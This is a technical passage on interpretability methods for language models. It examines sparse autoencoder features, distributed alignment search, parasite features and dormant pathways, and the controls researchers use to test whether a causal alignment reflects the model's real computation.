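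A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matches (9 per cent) never became active. A deliberately poor SAE recovered 18, and three of those matches (17 per cent) never became active. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 77 per cent for the poor SAE, but this comes from an earlier run and is not limited to recovered features. It counts 17 inactive matches out of all 22, and only one of the 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold. The poor SAE's recovery rate also rose from about 11 per cent in the earlier runs to 82 per cent in the repeat, so its results seem to depend heavily on details of training.

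The well-trained SAE's two failures occurred because the toy model stored pairs of features as opposite directions, while the SAE's encoder keeps only positive values. If one feature is (1, 0) and the other is (−1, 0), an SAE direction of (1, 0) matches both perfectly when the sign is ignored. For a hidden vector of (−0.5, 0), the dot product with that direction is −0.5, so the SAE feature stays at zero and ablating it changes nothing. Subtracting the same direction would still steer the model towards the second feature. A signed comparison would not have matched the SAE direction to the second feature, so these two cases show a flaw in the recovery measure as much as in the SAE.

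Bal also tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Seven met the threshold, and one of the seven matched features was inactive when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. More worryingly, a few SAE features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests a nearest match alone is poor evidence for a label.

### Shared features and their effects

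In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the SAE features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after written reasoning. They use "concept alignment" to mean the overlap between these two sets of features, not a match with a causal variable. They tested five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. To measure the effect of the shared features, they ablated them from the direct answer and recorded how much that answer's probability fell.

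The amount of overlap between the features activated by an explanation and those activated by an answer barely predicted how much the answer depended on the shared features. Of the examples with above-median overlap, 54 per cent also had an above-median effect, which is 1.08 times the base rate.

Ablating the shared features together lowered the answer's probability far more than ablating random features active in only one of the two cases, even when the changes were the same size. But ablating an equal number of features chosen only for their high activations had a slightly larger effect. The shared features may therefore matter mainly because they include the most active ones.

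A feature can also have a clear role without having the same effect every time. Hoang and colleagues removed individual SAE features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few features had effects in one consistent direction. The effects of features for facts about cities often varied along a few directions, while those of features for copying or following a rule in the prompt were much more scattered. A copying feature would be expected to have scattered effects, since it has to promote a different word in each text.

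Interchange interventions can handle features whose effect on the output depends on the prompt, because they compare the output with the correct answer for each pair of inputs rather than with a fixed change in the logits. In the multiple-choice tasks, a feature for "second option" should produce B in one question and Q in another, depending on how the options are labelled. Steering towards a single word could make that feature look unreliable even if it always led the model to choose the second option.

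### When there is no hypothesis

DAS can only test variables that someone has proposed. Feldhus and Kopf point out that any fixed list of concepts may miss what a model has learned, which is the strongest argument for SAEs. A single trained SAE can suggest features on any text, whereas DAS has to learn a new subspace for each variable and site.

Some of the features described earlier would have been hard to guess, such as Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature for plurals of animate nouns, a category that English verb agreement does not require. Few researchers would have included outrage in an account of a model's bad behaviour before seeing the feature that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found. Having seen it, they can design pairs of inputs that differ in outrage and test that variable directly.

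SAE features can also help repair a hypothesis that works only on some inputs. In Li and colleagues' study of how Gemma 2 2B finds a name in a list, SAE features predicted where the position hypothesis holds better than human-written labels did, even though the researchers had not matched any single feature with the position variable.

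## What a successful alignment establishes

When an alignment has a high IIA, researchers usually infer that the model implements the account they tested, because patching the feature changes the output as the account predicts. But they are using the model's behavior under patching to draw a conclusion about how it works when it isn't patched.

A model that implements the account, with the account's variable in the patched feature, will pass the test, but other models can pass it too. The alignment map may be flexible enough to produce the answers itself, the patch may act through a part of the model that is normally inactive, or the map may connect two directions that are separate in the model.

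### Any network, any account

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* contains a proof that, if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a network matches every account that solves its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs give different hidden vectors in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that leads to it.
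4. The network has room for all the account's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

Ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice.

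To see how the proof works, suppose the alignment map gives "17+25=" the coordinates (1, 1) and "30+47=" the coordinates (2, 2). Either coordinate alone identifies the whole input, and therefore the carry. Patching the first coordinate from the second sum into the first gives (2, 1), which neither input produces. The map can therefore be built to convert (2, 1) back into any hidden vector not already in use, including one from which the model outputs 32, as the carry account predicts. If the account's variable were the units digit of the answer, the map could be built to convert (2, 1) into a vector that leads to 47 instead.

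The same construction works for all possible texts. Patching creates only countably many new combinations, but uncountably many hidden vectors lead to each output, so the map always has an unused vector for each new combination. In effect, the map is a lookup table of the account's answers, and the model only needs to be able to output those answers.

The paper's experiments dropped the theorem's fifth assumption. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The variable was whether the giver is the person named first or second. With alignment maps built from invertible neural networks, IIA reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training.

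Even when a perfect map exists, it may be hard to learn. On the equality task from the first DAS experiments, the account in which the network stores the identity of the first vector scored near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. The alignments for the sentences about giving also failed on names that had not appeared in training.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the model stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means little. There is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

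### Do linear maps avoid the problem?

Standard DAS uses only rotations, so the proof does not cover it. The proof requires a map that can send every new combination to a separately chosen hidden vector, and a rotation cannot do that.

The experiments partly support this reply. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself. The above-chance scores of DAS on some untrained networks also suggest this.

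Choosing linear maps also assumes that the model stores the variable in a linear subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps to researchers who have reason to believe this about their variable. That is sensible advice, but the model may not use a variable even if it seems to occupy a linear subspace.

### Patches that act through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues (2024) described how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* As Sutter and colleagues explain, the patch combines two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other affects the output but is dormant, meaning it does not vary on ordinary inputs.

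For example, suppose a hidden vector has three entries, u, v and c, and the model's preference for "are" over "is" equals c + 2v. Both c and u record whether the subject is plural, but no later computation uses u. On ordinary text, v is always zero, so the model chooses the verb using c alone.

| Hidden vector | u | v | c | Preference for "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
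| Plural subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular, with c patched from the plural | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular, patched halfway between u and v | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both patches produce exactly the plural's score. In the last row, the patch reads the difference in u and writes half of it to v, which then outweighs c. DAS could find either direction, with the same IIA, although only c explains how the model chooses verbs.

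Makelov and colleagues considered such subspaces unfaithful because they rely on directions that have no effect on the rest of the model. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that a genuine feature can also lie partly along such directions. Suppose a model represents plural as (1, 1) and singular as (−1, −1), and the next layer uses only the second entry. The feature's natural direction is (1, 1), even though its first entry has no effect. Geiger co-wrote both papers.

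This reply is right that a feature isn't false just because one of its components is ignored. But it does not show that any particular alignment works through the computation the model normally uses, and the last row of the table is still misleading. The two examples differ in that v never varies on ordinary text, while the second entry of (1, 1) does.

The remaining dispute is partly about the word "cause". According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Wu and colleagues also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The direction between u and v is a cause if a cause is anything that would change the verb when altered, but not if a cause has to help produce the verb on ordinary text. Explaining the model's behaviour requires the second, stricter definition.

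Researchers can look for dormant pathways by checking whether patched hidden vectors resemble ordinary ones. In the example, a v of 1 would be a clear warning, because v is always 0 without patching.

### Parasite features

This check is less reliable when both directions are active on ordinary text. Sutter and colleagues call an alignment a "parasite feature" if it links two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output.

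A deliberately absurd account of English illustrates this. In it, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so it predicts "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". A competent model does not follow this rule, but it probably records the subject's gender, which it needs to choose "he" or "she".

Let the first coordinate of a hidden vector be the gender signal, which plays no part in choosing the verb, and let the second be the verb's number, with positive values for plural. "Man" is (−3, −1) and "woman" is (3, −1), so the model chooses "is" after both. Now take "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, and patch along the direction halfway between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the vectors is (6, 0), and its component along that direction is (3, 3), so

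h′ = (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The second coordinate is now positive, and the model chooses "are". Patching from "man" into "woman" gives (0, −4), which keeps the verb singular. Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although both subjects are singular and the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. More general linear maps can use two different directions:

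h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

The patch reads the difference between the inputs along r and writes it along w, and the only requirement is that r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0.4), patching "woman" into "man" gives (−3, −1) + 6 × (1, 0.4) = (3, 1.4). This map reads only gender but changes both gender and verb number.

### When a linear map can create a parasite

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three conditions:

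1. One direction separates the two groups of inputs. One group has values above a threshold δ_disc and the other has values below −δ_disc.
2. Another direction steers the output. Values above a threshold δ_steer lead to one output and values below −δ_steer to the other.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc).

In the third condition, "gap" is the smallest distance between an ordinary hidden vector and a steering threshold. "Spread" is the largest difference within a group along the separating direction, and "max" is the largest absolute value that ordinary inputs have along the steering direction.

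The inequality ensures that a patch between groups is strong enough to change the output, while a patch within a group is too weak. Suppose feminine subjects have gender values between 2.5 and 3.5, masculine subjects have values between −3.5 and −2.5, and the verb coordinate is always −1 with a steering threshold of 0.5. The gap is 0.5, the spread is 1 and the right-hand side is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3, so the inequality holds. With the map above, a patch from a feminine to a masculine subject raises the verb coordinate by at least 5 × 0.4 = 2, from −1 to at least 1. A patch between two feminine subjects moves it by at most 0.4, so it stays below −0.5.

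None of these conditions requires gender and verb number to be related. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify the difference it reads, so δ_disc must exceed max + δ_steer. The spreads along the two directions must also sum to less than twice the gap. In the example both sides equal 1, so this last condition narrowly fails, but it would hold if the subjects were grouped slightly more tightly.

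For patches within a group, the proof shows only that the output does not change. It therefore assumes, without stating it, that the model's unpatched output already matches the account. The gender account doesn't meet this requirement, since the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter" without any patch. Checking unpatched outputs would be enough to reject it. A parasite is more likely to mislead researchers when it fits a plausible account of something the model does well.

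### The gender and carry experiments

Sutter and colleagues looked for both kinds of parasite in real models. Their alignment map was only slightly more flexible than the one in standard DAS. It rotated the hidden vector, then applied an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates. They patched one of those two.

For the gender account, the researchers trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In pythia-1b, the new map controlled the verb more strongly than a rotation did. In Qwen2-1.5b, the new map raised the odds of the verb that the false account predicts about 17-fold at the best layer, while a rotation raised them about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, both raised the odds about 12-fold, so rotations may be able to find parasites in that model, though the study did not investigate this.

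The other account was that the model uses a carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B solved over 99 per cent of the sums, but *MIB* had not found convincing evidence of a carry with rotations. With the new map, patches in layer 20 gave the predicted answer for at least 96.6 per cent of test pairs. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that Llama uses a carry.

To test that reading, Sutter and colleagues measured what they call the intervention landscape. They moved randomly chosen test prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane the map had learned and recorded how the output changed at each point.

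The same analysis of ordinary number agreement in pythia-1b provides a comparison. Singular subjects lay in the region where the model assigns higher probability to singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region where plural verbs are more probable. The same direction could both separate singular from plural subjects and steer the verb's number.

The carry showed a different pattern. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal. All the unpatched sums lay in a region where the answer did not change, so moving a sum from the "no carry" group to the "carry" group within that region would not change its answer. The gender landscape had the same pattern.

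In a further test, they trained versions of the map in which the carry signal changes the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version worked on at least 96.6 per cent of pairs. In the version that uses 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No sensible account of addition has a carry worth 3, so the map's success with 10 is not good evidence that the model has a carry worth 10.

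Finally, they ablated the two-dimensional subspace, and accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Ablating ten random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a variation of 0.13. The learned subspace therefore mattered slightly more than a random one, but Llama could add almost as well without it. They caution that models can compensate for ablated components, so a small drop does not prove that Llama does not normally use the subspace.

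The carry case is less clear-cut than the gender case because a carry and a change of 10 are related in arithmetic. The argument that this alignment is a parasite depends on the combined evidence from the landscape, the other amounts and the ablation. Llama could still store a carry variable nonlinearly.

### Several accounts of the same network

Even when an alignment follows the model's normal route, other accounts of the computation may also fit. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it. The table with u, v and c is an example of the second case, because two different directions can each be aligned with "the subject is plural".

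For several algorithms in one network, consider a network that receives three bits, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Its hidden vector simply stores the three bits, and a later layer combines them in one step. Two accounts of how it works are:

- The network first computes whether a and b differ, then compares the result with c.
- The network first computes whether b and c differ, then compares the result with a.

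Let the base be (0, 1, 1) and the source (1, 1, 0), which both have the output 0. Patching a and b together tests the first account. This changes the hidden vector to (1, 1, 1) and the output to 1. The account also predicts 1, because a and b do not differ in the source and c is 1 in the base. Patching b and c together tests the second account. This changes the hidden vector to (0, 1, 0) and the output is again 1, as predicted.

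Both accounts have an IIA of 100 per cent on all possible pairs, yet the network computes neither of the intermediate results. Patching *a* alone would show that the bits are still separate. Geiger and colleagues found something similar in BERT, where the subspace for a relation between two words encoded the words themselves.

Some ambiguity in the choice of coordinates is harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider accounts in which each variable corresponds to its own block of coordinates. They prove that every such account survives invertible changes within blocks followed by a reordering of the coordinates, as long as one tracks where each block went. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one account.

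In DAS, rotating the 16 directions of a carry subspace among themselves leaves every patch the same, so the subspace as a whole can have a meaning even if its individual directions do not. Mixing blocks, however, can change what an intervention does. Suppose two bits, x₁ and x₂, are replaced with y₁, which is 1 if they differ, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so an operation that set one variable to a fixed value now depends on the other variable.

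### Which controls answer which objection

No single control deals with all these problems.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same map on a model with random weights | The map solves the task by itself | Dormant pathways and parasites in the trained model |
| Patch random subspaces of the same size | Any patch of this size has the effect | A misleading subspace found by training |
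| Train the map on a variable that the model cannot be using | The map can link almost any signal to almost any output | Several plausible accounts that all fit |
| Ablate the subspace | The model works equally well without it | Several accounts that use the same information |
| Test on new kinds of input | The map has memorised its training examples | Parasites that rely on general signals |
| Test for a double dissociation | One patch changes everything together | Two parasites that steer different outputs |

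Testing on new inputs exposed the nonlinear maps that had learned particular names, but it does not reliably expose parasites. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B to make the topic of a review control its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They tested it with nouns and adjectives absent from training. Under this rule, patching from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into the same sentence about a concert should make "negative" more likely, although both sentences are positive. On average, patches between topics raised the probability of the target answer relative to the other answer by a factor of about 37. Patches between two nouns on the same topic also shifted the output, so the imitation was imperfect.

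In a double dissociation, patching one subspace changes one behaviour but not a second, and patching another subspace does the reverse. This is stronger evidence than a single successful patch, which might have changed both behaviours.

### A worked case: mental spaces

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, combine several of these controls. They studied how models keep facts about reality apart from facts about paintings, beliefs, dreams or the past. A typical prompt states that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. They hypothesise that the model has a "router", a feature that selects which of these contexts the model reads the colour from.

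Experiments using DAS on Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B showed that a subspace with at most four dimensions could control which colour the model gave. A subspace trained on one type of context, such as beliefs, also controlled the answer in others, such as fiction or the past. On an index of this transfer, the three model families scored between 0.71 and 0.89, well above the scores for random subspaces.

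Steele and colleagues respond directly to the proof about unrestricted alignment maps:

- They allow only linear subspaces with perpendicular directions.
- They measure what random subspaces and simpler patches achieve, and credit the learned subspace only with the margin above that.
- They test whether the subspace transfers between types of context.
- They test for a double dissociation between the colour that the model reports and the colour that it uses in reasoning.

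In the last test, the prompt contains a rule that assigns objects to recipients by colour, and the model can output either the object's colour or its recipient. Steele and colleagues report that separate subspaces control these two answers, so the value the model outputs can differ from the one it uses in reasoning. Another test, of whether the real and painted colours can be controlled separately, succeeded only partly, and they do not base their main claim on it.

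Their choice of prompts rules out some simpler explanations. They varied whether reality or the painting came first, because the subspace might otherwise have encoded only the order of the two statements. They also used properties other than colour, such as size and mood, to check that the subspace was not just a direction for colour words. These checks matter especially for Qwen, where they patched layer 34 of 36. A subspace that close to the output could hold little more than the answer.

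The steering test compared the learned direction with 20 random ones, because a single random direction had proved an unreliable baseline. It used the best strength for each direction, chosen in the same way for all of them. Otherwise, the learned direction could have looked better simply because more strengths had been tried for it.

These controls make it unlikely that the alignment is just a flexible map fitted to its training examples, but they are weaker evidence against a parasite. If the models have a general signal for "not reality", a map could connect it to a direction that steers the answer, and the connection would probably transfer from beliefs to paintings because both contexts share the signal. The checks Steele and colleagues list against the flexible-map objection do not include ablating the subspace or training the same map on a deliberately false account. For example, one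 could train a subspace so that choosing between reality and the painting changes an unrelated property of the cup. If that worked equally well, success with colour would be much weaker evidence of a router.
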